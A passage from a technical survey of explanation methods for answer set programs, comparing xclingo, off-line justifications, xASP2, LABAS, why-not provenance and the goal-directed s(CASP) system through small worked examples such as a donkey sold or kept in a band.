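{ f(1,sold(d)) } :- f(donkey(d)), f(old(d)), as(sold(d)), sup(1).
```

The first rule checks that line 1 applies. The second is a choice rule, which allows the explanation to use line 1 for the sale once it contains reasons for `donkey(d)` and `old(d)`. The condition `not musician(d)` occurs only in the first rule, so the band never appears in the tree.

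Three more rules hold for all atoms:

```
f(A) :- f(L,A), as(A).
:- as(A), not f(A).
:- as(A), f(L,A), f(M,A), L != M.
```

The two constraints require exactly one rule for each atom in the answer set. Another constraint stops a disjunctive rule from producing two atoms. The sale has only one solution, in which lines 4, 5, 3 and 1 fire. If a second register also listed d as a donkey, on a new line 6, the second program would have two answer sets, one with `f(4,donkey(d))` and one with `f(6,donkey(d))`.

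An explanation must not contain cycles, but these rules need no condition to exclude them because the definition of answer sets already does. For example, the program consisting of the rules `p :- q.` and `q :- p.` and the fact `p.` has the answer set {p, q}. Deriving p from q and q from p would require `f(p)` and `f(q)` to support only each other, which no answer set of the second program allows. The only remaining explanation derives p from the fact and q from p.

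Cabalar and Muñiz prove that this encoding is sound and complete. Soundness means that every answer set of the second program describes a support graph without cycles. Completeness means that, for every such graph of the original answer set, some answer set of the second program describes it. A user who asks for all explanations therefore gets exactly those that fit the definition.

The theorems assume that the first round returned a genuine answer set, and they apply to the graph before filtering. They can't guarantee that the labels are accurate. If the programmer wrote "% is too ill to play" above line 1, xclingo would print that sentence, and the underlying graph would be unchanged and still correct.

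The program that xclingo runs is longer than the simplified version and uses names such as `_xclingo_model` for `as` and `_xclingo_f` for `f`. Muñiz Castro describes the two as equivalent apart from some added features. The longer program starts from the atoms that `show_trace` selects and works back to the atoms they depend on. This improves speed because alternative derivations of unrelated atoms don't multiply the number of explanations.

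### What the filters remove

The support graph for the sale has four nodes, but the printed tree has two lines because xclingo, by default, "forgets" every atom without a label. It removes these atoms and, wherever a path led through them, adds an arrow joining the two ends. Since `old(d)` has no label, the path from `age(d,25)` through `old(d)` to `sold(d)` becomes a single arrow, and the donkey's age becomes the immediate reason for its sale.

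The reader no longer sees that the program has a category "old", or that a rule links the age to the sale. The manager cannot tell from the tree whether a 15-year-old donkey would be safe. A label on line 3, such as "% is over the age limit of 10", would restore this information.

Muting instead cuts arrows without reconnecting anything. `%!mute {old(D)}.` removes the arrows that lead from `old(d)` to other atoms, so the tree shrinks to "The manager sells d", without the age or the category. Placed above a rule, `%!mute_body.` removes the arrows from the rule's premises to the atoms it produces.

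xclingo cuts first and forgets afterwards. In the opposite order, the new arrow from the age to the sale would already exist when the cut came, and muting `old(d)` would have no effect.

Cabalar and Muñiz illustrate muting with a program about celebrity weddings and divorces. One rule derives that someone is a person if they have had a wedding. Another makes a person single if there is no evidence of a current marriage. If `person` has neither a label nor a `mute` annotation, xclingo gives Brad's 2014 wedding to Angelina as the reason he is single.

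Forgetting has removed the step that connects the wedding to Brad being single. The wedding establishes that Brad is a person, and the rule for being single applies only to persons. Labelling `person` restores this step, and the explanation becomes odd but intelligible. Muting `person` drops the wedding, leaving only the statement that Brad is single because the program could not prove a marriage.

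Muting also reduces the number of explanations from 32 to one. The program can use each wedding in two directions to show that someone is a person. Brad and Angelina have each had two weddings, which gives four ways for each of them, and Jennifer has had one, which gives two, so there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 explanations. Once the filters remove the parts that differ, the explanations are identical, and xclingo prints only one.

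### The first version and the broken circuit

*A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) presented the first version of xclingo. The tool added auxiliary predicates to the original program to record which rules had fired, solved the extended program, and built derivation trees from those records. The method followed the causal justifications described earlier, but it guaranteed only that the derivations were correct, not that they were minimal. It also built every derivation, whereas the second version stops once it has produced the number of explanations the user requests.

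As with the two riflemen on each hill, a single explanation can leave out an alternative. When Muñiz Castro asks for only one explanation of the answer set with both of Gabriel's offences, xclingo prints the drunk driving and omits the resistance. Users who know what they are looking for can add constraints to the second program, for example to get only explanations in which Gabriel's sentence depends on the resistance.

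The main example in the 2020 paper is a diagnosis problem that Balduccini and Gelfond published in 2003. An agent closes a switch, s1, which should activate a relay. The relay should then close a second switch, s2, which should light a bulb, but the bulb stays dark. Either something has broken the bulb, or a power surge has damaged the relay, or both. (The bulb is protected against surges.) The program has one answer set for each of the three possibilities.

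| What happened | Printed reasons why the light is off |
|---|---|
| Something broke the bulb | The bulb is damaged, because something broke it |
| Power surge | s2 was initially open |
| Both | Two alternative trees, one for each of the reasons above |

Handwritten labels can make a tree much shorter. The tree for the broken bulb has twelve entries with automatic labels, many of them about time steps, but only three with handwritten ones. The last of the three reads "Hypothesis: something has broken the bulb at 1". Cabalar and colleagues put the word "Hypothesis" in the label themselves; xclingo did not infer it. Without that word, the guess would look like an established fact.

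When a tool follows only positive premises, its explanation can omit an important cause, as the answer set with only the surge shows. The surge damaged the relay, which is why s2 never closed, but the tree for the light doesn't include the surge. It traces the darkness to s2 being open at the start, using a rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. The "unless" is a default negation, which the tool doesn't follow, so the tree leaves out the relay. The surge appears in a separate tree only because the programmer also asked about the relay. A technician who asked only about the light would learn that s2 was open at the start, which is normal, but not that the surge had damaged the relay.

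Cabalar and colleagues leave out negative premises on purpose. If the light is still off after twenty time steps, an explanation with negative premises would have to cover all the combinations of actions that could have turned it on but didn't happen. They consider this information relevant to why the light was not turned on, but not to why it stayed off. The distinction is reasonable for a long history in which nothing happens, but in the surge case, the event the technician needs to know about can only be found by tracing a negative premise.

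### Which parts of the language xclingo can explain

Eiter and colleagues say that xclingo supports disjunction and choice rules but not weak constraints, which penalise a solution instead of ruling it out, or aggregates. The thesis describes a simple treatment of aggregates, so whether xclingo supports them depends on what counts as support.

| Feature | Treatment in the second version |
|---|---|
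| Choice rules | Explains a chosen atom by the positive premises of the rule and of the chosen option |
| Disjunction | Lets each rule produce one atom from its head |
| Aggregates | Treats every contributing atom as a joint cause |
| Default negation | Checks it but leaves it out of the tree |
| Minimisation | Explains the atoms of a solution, but not why it is the best |
| Constraints | Ignores them, unless the program has no answer set |

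Muñiz Castro illustrates aggregates with a river that counts as polluted if its total pollution exceeds 50. The tree lists contributions of 30, 60, 10 and 30, although the 60 alone would have been enough. A factory that contributed 10 might object to being listed as a cause in the same way as the others. The thesis suggests looking for a smaller set of causes in such cases, but leaves open whether that should be the default.

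The same tree gives the total as 100, although the four contributions add up to 130. ASP adds up the members of a set, so it counts equal entries once unless the programmer includes something to tell them apart. The program therefore counts only one of the two contributions of 30. The tree shows the program's calculation correctly, and a reader who checks the arithmetic can discover that the program undercounts the pollution.

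The code in the thesis may be too strict for disjunctive rules. The constraint that stops a rule from producing two atoms compares rule numbers but ignores the values of the variables. Suppose the rule `sold(D) ; musician(D) :- donkey(D).` applies to two donkeys, and the manager sells one and keeps the other in the band. Both atoms come from the same numbered rule, so the constraint, taken literally, forbids this, and a user who asked about both donkeys would get no explanation. The simplified program of Cabalar and Muñiz avoids the problem by giving each ground instance of a rule its own label.

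If the original program has no answer set, xclingo relaxes any constraints that have a `trace_rule` label by giving each one a head that records a violation. It then solves the program again, minimises the number of violations and explains those that remain. Muñiz Castro tries this on a program that looks for a round trip through five points, one of which has no connections. The first solution breaks the rules at all five points, but the last produces only the message "I can't reach vertex 5 from vertex 1", which points to the mistake in the data.

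The method is less informative when two constraints conflict. In the contradictory donkey program, the band accepts no musicians over 21, but a donkey that can sing must be a musician. If both constraints are labelled, the best solution violates only one, and xclingo would report that one as the problem. The manager would not learn that dropping the other constraint would also restore a solution.

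### Decision trees and medicines

Programmers have also used xclingo to explain systems that were not originally answer set programs. Text2ALM answers questions about short stories, and Cabalar and Muñiz mention a version that uses xclingo to explain its answers. Muñiz Castro describes two applications to machine learning as proofs of concept, both meant for users without a background in logic.

One of them concerns 3D printing of medicines, where researchers use machine learning to predict whether a formulation will print. aspBEEF, an ASP program, encloses groups of these predictions in boxes, and xclingo turns the result into text. aspBEEF doesn't need access to the model's inner workings because it works from the predictions.

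The other application supports decisions about liver transplants. It uses a decision tree, a model that reaches a prediction by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to a case. The Crystal-tree package translates a trained tree into ASP rules, adds annotations and passes the result to xclingo, which prints the conditions that led to the prediction. Users can replace the default labels with their own, and the thesis includes explanations in Spanish as well as English.

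These explanations follow the decision tree closely, but a tree's conditions can make poor reasons. Muñiz Castro gives a small invented example that predicts health risks from smoking, alcoholism and age. The tree classifies an alcoholic over 35 who doesn't smoke as "high risk", and the explanation lists not smoking as one of the reasons. The tree tests for smoking first because this helps separate the cases in its training data. Translating the tree into rules keeps this test, but that doesn't make it a cause. The thesis also shows a branch from the transplant work that has no clinical significance, and the explanation it produces. A doctor could use such an explanation to spot a questionable branch, but would be wrong to read it as a medical argument.

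## Why an atom is false: missing rules, blocked rules, circles and assumptions

xclingo explains only atoms that are true. If the manager sells the donkey and someone asks why it isn't in the band, the tool prints nothing, because `musician(d)` is absent from the answer set and so has no node in the support graph.

One derivation is enough to make an atom true, but an atom is false only if every possible derivation fails. Suppose the manager also sells lame donkeys:

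```
sold(D) :- donkey(D), old(D),  not musician(D).
sold(D) :- donkey(D), lame(D), not musician(D).
```

Either rule is enough to explain a sale, but to explain why the manager keeps a donkey, a tool has to find a failed condition in each rule. If the donkey is a musician, that fact is enough, because neither rule applies to musicians. Otherwise the explanation needs two facts, that the donkey isn't old and that it isn't lame.

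Once an explanation includes negative premises, it also runs into the circle between the sale and the band. The methods below differ mostly in how they treat that circle. (The s(CASP) system, the subject of the next section, instead compiles extra rules, called dual rules, that state when an atom fails.)

### Off-line justifications

*Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib, 2008) combines both kinds of reason in one graph, called an off-line justification. Each node is an atom with a sign, plus if the atom is true in the answer set and minus if it is false. Arrows run from an atom to its reasons, the opposite direction to those in a support graph. Each arrow also has a sign, plus for an ordinary premise and minus for a premise under `not`.

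For a true atom, the graph uses one rule whose body is true and draws an arrow to each of its premises, with plus arrows leading to true atoms and minus arrows to false ones. For a false atom, the graph shows a set of failed conditions that blocks every rule for that atom. A plus arrow then leads to a false atom that a rule required to be true, and a minus arrow leads to a true atom that a rule required to be false.

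The set of failed conditions must be minimal, meaning that dropping any one of them would leave some rule unblocked. Under the two rules above, there are two minimal sets for a young and healthy donkey in the band. One contains only "musician", and the other contains "not old" and "not lame". A set with "musician" and "not old" would also block both rules, but it isn't minimal because "musician" alone blocks them. Finding one minimal set is computationally easy.

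A path through the graph can stop at one of three end points. "Fact" explains a true atom that needs no premises. "No rule" explains a false atom that no rule could produce. "Assume" marks a false atom that the method leaves unexplained. The small programs below show the different ways an atom q can be false.

| How q comes to be false | Program | Answer set | Justification of q |
|---|---|---|---|
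| It has no rule | `p :- not q.` | {p} | no rule |
| A premise is missing | `q :- r.` | { } | r is false, and r has no rule |
| An exception holds | `p.` `q :- not p.` | {p} | p is true, and p is a fact |
| Its only support is circular | `q :- r.` `r :- q.` | { } | r is false, and r is false because q is |
| The answer set rests on a guess | `p :- not q.` `q :- not p.` | {p} | assume |

Like support graphs, off-line justifications may not contain a circle of plus arrows between true atoms. The definition permits one between false atoms because, in a case like this, the arrows can only point from each atom to the other: the only rule for q has r as its only premise, and the only rule for r has q as its only premise. The circle is an odd explanation, though. Both atoms are false because neither has any support from outside the pair, which no single arrow can express.

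Circles can also turn up where nobody needs them. In the original five-line program, the five-year-old donkey joins the band without any guess, because it isn't old. Yet `sold(d)` has two off-line justifications:

- `old(d)` is false, and it has no rule.
- `musician(d)` is true, because `donkey(d)` is a fact and `sold(d)` is false.

The second justification is circular, but the definition allows it because it forbids only circles of plus arrows at true atoms, and this circle includes minus arrows. Fandinno and Schulz discuss a program of exactly this form and point out that every true atom has at least one justification without a circle. Pontelli and colleagues prove the corresponding result for all atoms that are true or false in the well-founded model. So a justification without a circle always exists here, but a tool that returns any valid justification may return the circular one. A manager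 who read that the donkey stays because it is a musician, and is a musician because it stays, would think the decision could have gone the other way.

An off-line justification also needs a finished answer set. For programs that have no answer set, Pontelli and colleagues defined on-line justifications, which explain atoms at an intermediate step of the solver's search. A programmer can interrupt the search when an atom receives two conflicting values and look at the reasons for each.

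### From "no rule" to "assume"

The program "p if not q" has the answer set {p}, and q is false because no rule can derive it. If we add the rule "q if not p", {p} is still an answer set, and the solver may print the same line as before. But q now has a rule, p blocks that rule, and p holds only because q is false. Fandinno and Schulz use this pair of programs to show how the end point of q's justification changes from "no rule" to "assume". The justification of p runs through q, so it changes in the same place.

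The method could have drawn the circle from q to p and back. It cuts the circle at the false atom because a true atom must have a derivation, while a false one can simply lack one. To keep this from becoming an excuse for every absence, the definition restricts what a justification may assume. An atom is a candidate only if

- it occurs under `not` somewhere in the program,
- it is false in the answer set, and
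- the well-founded model leaves it undefined.

The last condition excludes false atoms that need no guess, such as `sold(d)` for the young donkey. To test a set of candidates, we delete every rule whose head is in the set, which forces those atoms to be false, and compute the well-founded model of the remaining rules. The candidates are a valid set of assumptions if that model makes every atom true or false and agrees with the answer set.

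In the answer set that contains `sold(d)`, the only candidate assumption is `musician(d)`. The empty set fails the test because the well-founded model of the full program leaves both `sold(d)` and `musician(d)` undefined. Deleting line 2 leaves no rule for `musician(d)`, so line 1 applies and `sold(d)` follows without a guess. The justification of `sold(d)` therefore has arrows to `donkey(d)`, `old(d)` and `musician(d)`, and the branch through `musician(d)` ends at "assume". In the other answer set, `sold(d)` is the assumption.

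Assuming that all the candidates are false always passes the test, but this can be more than necessary. Fandinno and Schulz extend their example with "r if not p" and "s if not r". In the answer set {p, s}, both q and r are candidates. Assuming that q is false is enough, since p then follows, p blocks r, and s follows from the absence of r. Assuming that both are false is also valid, but the justification of s then stops at r, even though p explains why r is false. Allowing only minimal sets of assumptions rules out this second justification.

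An atom that a justification assumes false may be false in every answer set, as the ban on musicians over 21 shows. Off-line justifications work on rules with heads, so the ban takes the form of the `fail` rule from the discussion of the well-founded model. That model leaves `musician(d)` undefined, and assuming it false settles everything else. The justification of the sale therefore ends at the same assumption as before, although the donkey is now not a musician in any answer set.

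### xASP2: as few assumptions as possible

*Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Trieu and colleagues, 2023) presented xASP2, a tool that builds such graphs without circles and for a larger part of the language. xASP2 replaced xASP, which relied partly on Prolog. A later, longer journal article by Alviano, Trieu and colleagues, *The XAI system for answer set programming xASP2*, adds further experiments and a web application for browsing the graphs.

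One could explain any answer set by assuming that all its false atoms are false and deriving the true ones from there. Alviano and colleagues prove that this always works, and they reject it as "explanation by faith". xASP2 looks for the smallest set of assumptions from which it can rebuild the whole answer set. Like the second version of xclingo, it does this with further answer set programs:

1. It turns the program, the answer set and the atom in question into facts about which atoms are true or false and which rules contain them. It also records the atoms that are false without guessing.
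2. A second program guesses which false atoms to assume and gives every other atom exactly one reason. Weak constraints penalise each assumption, and penalise assuming the atom in question most of all.
3. With the assumptions fixed, clingo computes an order in which the remaining atoms receive their values.
4. A last program draws the links, and the tool keeps only the part of the graph that the atom in question can reach.

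The order in step 3 prevents circles because a false atom may link only to something that already has a value. An atom can have one of six reasons for its value.

| Reason | When it applies | Links lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Support | A rule for the atom has a true body | All premises of the rule |
| Lack of support | Every rule for the atom fails | One failed condition per rule |
| Constraint | The atom would complete the body of a constraint, or of a rule with a false head | The other premises, and the head if there is one |
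| Choice rule | The rule has already chosen as many atoms as it allows | The chosen atoms and the premises |
| Well-founded | The atom is false without guessing | Nothing |
| Assumption | The tool takes the atom as false | Nothing |

For `sold(d)` in the five-line program, these definitions give the following graph, written here as a tree:

```
sold(d)            true    support, line 1
|- donkey(d)       true    support, line 4
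|- old(d)          true    support, line 3
|  |- donkey(d)    true    support, line 4
|  `- age(d,25)    true    support, line 5
`- musician(d)     false   assumption
```

The tree has one more branch than the support graph, and the manager can see from that branch that the rules alone did not force the sale. If the question is about `musician(d)`, the whole graph is a single node labelled "assumption". The tool avoids assuming the atom in question when it can, but here no other assumption reproduces the answer set.

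The ban on musicians over 21 changes this graph. The donkey's age is 25, so `musician(d)` is false because making it true would satisfy the body of the constraint. The set of assumptions is empty. The branch for the band now leads to the constraint and to `age(d,25)`, whereas in an off-line justification it still ends at "assume". xASP2 treats constraints as reasons for falsity, so its graph differs with and without the ban, while a derivation from positive premises does not.

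In programs without choice rules, an empty set of assumptions means that no other answer set exists, since each step of the derivation holds in every answer set. The reverse does not follow. Suppose the manager has to sell or keep both the donkey and a cat, and three constraints forbid every combination except keeping both animals:

```
sold(X)     :- animal(X), not musician(X).
musician(X) :- animal(X), not sold(X).
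:- sold(donkey), sold(cat).
:- sold(donkey), musician(cat).
:- musician(donkey), sold(cat).
```

There is only one answer set, but each constraint involves two undecided atoms, so xASP2 can't derive anything from the constraints until it assumes whether one of the animals is sold. To explain why the manager does not sell the donkey, it assumes that the cat is unsold, because it avoids assuming the atom it is explaining. To explain why the cat is unsold, it assumes that the donkey is unsold. Each graph is correct and free of circles, but the two explanations are circular when read together, and neither graph shows that both results were inevitable.

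Choice rules produce the opposite effect. If the manager's program contains `{ sold(D) } :- donkey(D).` and the answer set includes the sale, xASP2 explains `sold(d)` by the choice rule and the fact that d is a donkey. The explanation contains no assumption, although the program also allowed the manager to keep the donkey. If the answer set leaves out the sale, xASP2 treats the absence of `sold(d)` as an assumption, so the explanation shows the guess only when the atom is false.

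Alviano and colleagues acknowledge that such graphs can be too simple, but say this is by design, since the tool explains why an atom is present, not why it had to be present. The graph also omits constraints that force an atom to be true. They recommend replacing the choice with two rules that block each other through default negation. For the donkey, that means going back to a pair of rules like lines 1 and 2, which brings the assumption back. A programmer who wants the explanation to show the guesses therefore has to write the program so that it does.

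xASP2 also doesn't explain why an atom is false when its falsity follows without guessing. There is no rule for `old(d)`, so the five-year-old donkey can't be sold, and `sold(d)` is already false before xASP2 builds its explanation. The node for `sold(d)` gets the label "well-founded" and no links. This avoids the needless circle in one of the off-line justifications, but it also omits the useful reason that the donkey isn't old.

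### What xASP2 covers and how fast it runs

xASP2 accepts ordinary rules, constraints, choice rules, comparisons, classical negation, function symbols and the common aggregates. The aggregates may not contain default negation, depend on their own results in a circle, or have more than one condition. Choice rules have to be unconditional or have a single simple condition. A rule's head is either one atom or a choice, so the version of the donkey program with `sold(D) ; musician(D)` is outside the range.

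For an aggregate, the graph adds a node and links it to the atoms that the aggregate counts or adds up. Alviano and colleagues also apply the tool to planning. In a world of two blocks, where block a is on block b, a user asks why the plan can't begin by putting block a on the table. The graph leads to the constraint that forbids actions whose preconditions fail, and to the atom for the agent holding block a, which is false.

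A commercial program with 420 rules and 651 facts motivated the development of xASP2. The program's developers expected one answer set and got two. They suspected that rules from different modules were interacting, and it took them about three weeks of full-time work to find out. On a laptop, xASP2 later computed a graph for the unexpected atom in an average of 14.85 seconds. Ten randomly selected atoms took about the same time.

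The graph for the unexpected atom has 65 nodes and 87 links. It involves 30 of the 420 rules and 11 of the 651 facts, and exactly one of its end points is an assumption. Cutting the search from 420 rules to 30 is a large gain for someone looking for a mistake. But the 15 seconds don't include the time to read the graph, so they aren't comparable with the three weeks.

Latin squares, grids in which no number repeats in a row or column, show how the graphs grow. The tests ran on a server.

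| | 4×4 grid | 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 16 | 81 |
| Average time per question | 1.38 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Average memory | 68 MB | 438 MB |
| Average number of links | 77 | 527 |
| Assumptions | 1 | 2 |

The number of assumptions stays tiny, but the explanation is still long because the graph around them becomes too large to take in. The web application helps somewhat. It shows the reason for a node when the user points at it, and can highlight selected nodes and links.

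### LABAS: arguments and attacks

Schulz and Toni (2014), in *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation*, take a different view of the circle between the sale and the band. They translate the program into a debate. An argument for an atom is a derivation that goes back to facts and to statements of the form `not a`. It attacks every argument that relies on the absence of its conclusion. The donkey program has two arguments of interest:

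- The argument for the sale relies on the facts `donkey(d)` and `age(d,25)` and on `not musician(d)`.
- The argument for the band relies on the fact `donkey(d)` and on `not sold(d)`.

Each attacks the other. The list omits `old(d)` because the method keeps only the conclusion and the starting points of a derivation. Schulz and Toni argue that intermediate steps make explanations of large programs hard to read. A user who needs the steps can recover them from the underlying arguments.

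An answer set determines which arguments succeed, and an attack tree shows why. Its root is the argument in question. Below a successful argument, the tree places all its attackers, because each of them must be defeated. Below a failed argument, it places just one successful attacker, because one is enough to defeat it. In the tree for the sale, the argument for the band appears below the argument for the sale, which then appears again below the argument for the band, and this repeats without end.

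Schulz and Toni make this finite by converting the tree into a graph of atoms and negative statements, in which repeated arguments appear only once. They call the result a LABAS justification, short for "labelled ABA-based answer set justification", where ABA stands for assumption-based argumentation. For the false atom `musician(d)`, it contains these relations:

```
not sold(d)       fails to support   musician(d)
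sold(d)           attacks            not sold(d)         (succeeds)
donkey(d)         supports           sold(d)
age(d,25)         supports           sold(d)
not musician(d)   supports           sold(d)
musician(d)       attacks            not musician(d)     (fails)
```

Off-line justifications and xASP2 stop at the label "assumption", whereas this graph goes on to explain the assumption, which Schulz and Toni count as an advantage. The graph shows what the donkey's place in the band conflicts with, which the label leaves out. But the explanation is circular, and in the other answer set the same two arguments attack each other with the results reversed. The graph doesn't show why the sale holds in this answer set and the place in the band does not. The label "assumption" at least stops the reader from looking for a reason that the program does not contain.

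The method handles true and false atoms differently at the level of the whole justification too. For a true atom, it uses one attack tree for one successful argument. For a false atom, it collects all attack trees for all arguments, since each argument could have made the atom true. The example in the paper is a program that advises a doctor on treating a short-sighted student called Peter. The doctor wants laser surgery, but the program recommends implanting a lens. Its rule for surgery requires that the patient is short-sighted, is not short of money and is not due to receive corrective lenses. Only one argument for surgery exists, but two attackers defeat it:

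- Peter is short of money, because he is a student and the program has no evidence that his parents are rich.
- Peter should have corrective lenses, because he is short-sighted and is not having laser surgery.

The LABAS justification contains both. An off-line justification would contain only one, since either condition blocks the only rule for surgery. A doctor who saw only the argument from corrective lenses would learn little, because it is circular and depends on what he is asking about. The argument from money is not circular, and it gives him something to check, such as whether anyone asked about the parents.

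The definition gives no explanation for the simplest kind of false atom. If no argument for an atom exists, there is nothing to attack, so the LABAS justification is the empty set. This happens when an atom has no rule, or when its rules can never reach a fact, as in the circle "q if r" and "r if q". In the donkey example, no argument supports `old(d)`, so none supports `sold(d)`, and a manager who asks why the five-year-old donkey is not for sale gets an empty answer. Off-line justifications distinguish these situations.

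A rule such as "q if q", together with the fact q, allows infinitely many arguments for q because a derivation can apply the rule any number of times. The justification of an atom that depends on q may then be infinite. According to Fandinno and Schulz, the online tool LABAS Justifier avoids this by applying each rule at most once in an argument. The method covers programs with classical negation, but not disjunction.

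### Why-not provenance: what would have to change

The reasons given so far for a false atom describe the program as it stands. Why-not provenance, which Damásio, Analyti and Antoniou proposed in 2013, instead identifies changes to the program that would alter the atom's truth value. The idea comes from databases, where provenance is the record of which entries a query result depends on.

The explanation is a logical formula instead of a graph. It lists alternatives, each a combination of conditions on which rules the program keeps or removes and which facts are added or left out. If the program already meets all the conditions of an alternative, that alternative is an actual reason for the atom to be true. Otherwise, the unmet conditions are the changes that would make the atom true.

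Suppose a program's only rule is "p if not q" (rule 1). The atom p is true because the program contains rule 1 and does not contain the fact q. The only way to make q true is to add it as a fact. If the program also contains "q if not p" (rule 2), another way to make q true is to delete rule 1, keep rule 2 and not add p as a fact. The two-rule program already has an answer set, {q}, in which q is true, but deleting rule 1 makes {q} the only answer set.

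The 25-year-old donkey would be certain to join the band if one added `musician(d)` as a fact, or deleted line 1, line 3 or the donkey's age. For the young donkey, adding the fact `old(d)` only creates a conflict between lines 1 and 2, with one answer set in which it is sold and one in which it joins the band. To make the sale certain, one would have to delete line 2 as well, or else add `sold(d)` directly.

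Answers of this kind are useful to someone who can act on them. A programmer can delete a line, but the manager can't change the donkey's age. One option is always to add the false atom as a fact, which is rarely informative. The method also still has to guess when it explains an answer set. According to Alviano and colleagues, it assumes that all the false atoms left undefined by the well-founded model are false, and it does not look for a smaller set of assumptions as xASP2 does.

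### The same false atom under each method

The table compares the explanations for two false atoms in the five-line program. `musician(d)` is false in the answer set where the manager sells the 25-year-old donkey, but the program also has an answer set where it is true. `sold(d)` is false in every answer set when the donkey is five years old.

| Method | Why is `musician(d)` false? (age 25, sold) | Why is `sold(d)` false? (age 5) |
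|---|---|---|
| xclingo | No answer | No answer |
| Off-line justification | Assumption | `old(d)` has no rule; or a circle through `musician(d)` |
| xASP2 | Assumption | False without guessing, with no further reason |
| LABAS | `sold(d)` defeats the argument for the band, and itself relies on `not musician(d)` | Empty justification |
| Why-not provenance | It would be true if someone added it as a fact, or deleted line 1, line 3 or the age | It would be true if someone added it as a fact, or added `old(d)` and deleted line 2 |

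## Goal-directed proofs: the s(CASP) system

Most of the methods so far start from a finished answer set and reconstruct the reasons for it. With s(CASP), the user asks a question, such as whether the manager sells the donkey, and the system searches for a proof. If it finds one, the proof both answers the question and explains the answer. *Constraint Answer Set Programming without Grounding* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2018) presents s(CASP), which extends an earlier system, s(ASP), with support for numerical conditions on variables, such as T > 20.

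The search resembles that of Prolog, a logic programming language. To prove an atom, s(CASP) takes a rule with that atom as its head and tries to prove the premises one by one, until it reaches facts. When a premise fails, the system backtracks: it returns to its last choice and tries the next rule. s(CASP) keeps variables throughout the search instead of grounding them, so one answer can cover infinitely many values.

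Prolog treats `not p(X)` as true if it fails to prove `p(X)`. This is reliable only when X already has a value, because a failed proof does not show which values of X would make `p(X)` false. The s(CASP) compiler therefore adds dual rules to the program, which state when an atom does not hold. The system can then prove a negative statement the same way it proves a positive one. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* that if a query fails, the user can ask for its negation, and the proof of the negation explains the failure.

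### Deriving the dual rules

*Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) explains the method with a program about Bob. He goes to the opera if he is not at home, he is at home if he is not at the opera, and he stays at home on Monday.

```
opera(D) :- not home(D).
home(D)  :- not opera(D).
home(monday).
```

To prove `opera(D)`, s(CASP) needs a rule for `not home(D)`. The compiler derives it in four steps:

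1. Separate the two ways of being at home, and move the value `monday` from the head into the body. `home_1(D)` holds if `not opera(D)`, and `home_2(D)` holds if D = monday.
2. Replace "if" with "if and only if". This gives Clark's completion. `home(D)` then holds exactly when `home_1(D)` or `home_2(D)` holds.
3. Negate both sides. `not home(D)` holds exactly when "`home_1(D)` or `home_2(D)`" is false.
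4. Apply De Morgan's laws, by which "not (A or B)" becomes "not A and not B", and "not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B".

The result is three rules:

```
not home(D)   :- not home_1(D), not home_2(D).
not home_1(D) :- opera(D).
not home_2(D) :- D \= monday.
```

The sign `\=` means "is different from". Bob is not at home if both rules for being at home fail. The first fails if he is at the opera, and the second fails if the day is not Monday.

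A rule with several premises fails if any one of them does, so De Morgan's laws produce one dual rule for each premise. For line 1 of the donkey program, this gives:

```
not sold(D) :- not donkey(D).
not sold(D) :- donkey(D), not old(D).
not sold(D) :- donkey(D), old(D), musician(D).
```

Logically, the last premise of each rule would be enough. The compiler repeats the earlier premises so that the rules cover separate cases and the system does not prove the same thing twice.

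Variables that occur only in the body of a rule need an extra construct. Line 3 makes a donkey old if there is some age A that is recorded for it and exceeds 10. For the donkey not to be old, this must fail for all values of A:

```
not old(D)     :- forall(A, not old_1(D,A)).
not old_1(D,A) :- not donkey(D).
not old_1(D,A) :- donkey(D), not age(D,A).
not old_1(D,A) :- donkey(D), age(D,A), A <= 10.
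```

To evaluate `forall`, s(CASP) first runs the inner goal with A unbound. For the five-year-old donkey, the goal succeeds for every A other than 5, because the program records no other age. It then runs the goal with A = 5, which also succeeds because 5 is at most 10. No value is left, so `forall` succeeds. For the 25-year-old donkey, the goal would fail for A = 25, so `forall` would fail.

With these rules, s(CASP) can explain why the manager does not sell the young donkey. It proves `not sold(d)` from `donkey(d)` and `not old(d)`, and traces `not old(d)` to the donkey's recorded age. xASP2 and LABAS do not give this reason. The circular off-line justification cannot arise here, since the third rule for `not sold` applies only to old donkeys.

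### The proof of "any day except Monday"

The query `?- opera(A).` asks on which days Bob goes to the opera. The proof has four steps:

1. `opera(A)` requires `not home(A)`.
2. `not home(A)` requires `not home_1(A)` and `not home_2(A)`.
3. `not home_1(A)` requires `opera(A)`, which s(CASP) is already trying to prove. The system accepts this circle and marks `opera(A)` as assumed.
4. `not home_2(A)` requires A to differ from `monday`. A has no value yet, so s(CASP) records the condition and attaches it to A everywhere in the proof.

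The answer is `A \= monday`. It covers every day except Monday, and also values that are not days, because no rule in the program defines what a day is.

For clingo, Arias and colleagues had to add a list of the seven days, because a grounder needs a finite set of values. The program then has 64 answer sets, since Bob can be at home or at the opera on each of the six days after Monday. The narrower query `?- opera(tuesday).` still leaves 32, and xclingo took ten times as long as s(CASP) because it explained all of them.

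A single compact answer shows only that an opera visit on Tuesday is possible. The query `?- home(tuesday).` also succeeds, with a proof that belongs to a different answer set. Two successful queries may therefore describe incompatible solutions. To find out whether two statements can both hold in the same answer set, the user has to put them into one query.

Leaving variables open also changes the meaning of some programs. Arias and colleagues give the example of a program with the fact `married(john).` and the constraint `:- not married(X).` Most solvers reject the constraint because no positive premise limits X. s(ASP) accepts it, and the constraint then requires everyone to be married, including individuals the program never names. The program establishes only that John is married, so it has no answer set.

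### Circles in the proof

Searching backwards can lead from an atom to that same atom again, and without a check the system would loop forever. How s(CASP) handles such a loop depends on the number of negations in it.

| Negations on the way back | Example | Result of the query `?- p.` |
|---|---|---|
| None | `p :- q.` `q :- p.` | Fails |
| Odd number | `p :- q.` `q :- not r.` `r :- p.` | Fails |
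| Even number (at least two) | `p :- not q.` `q :- not p.` | Succeeds, with p marked as assumed |

In the first program, p and q would support only each other. Without this check, the dual rules would accept {p, q}, as Clark's completion does.

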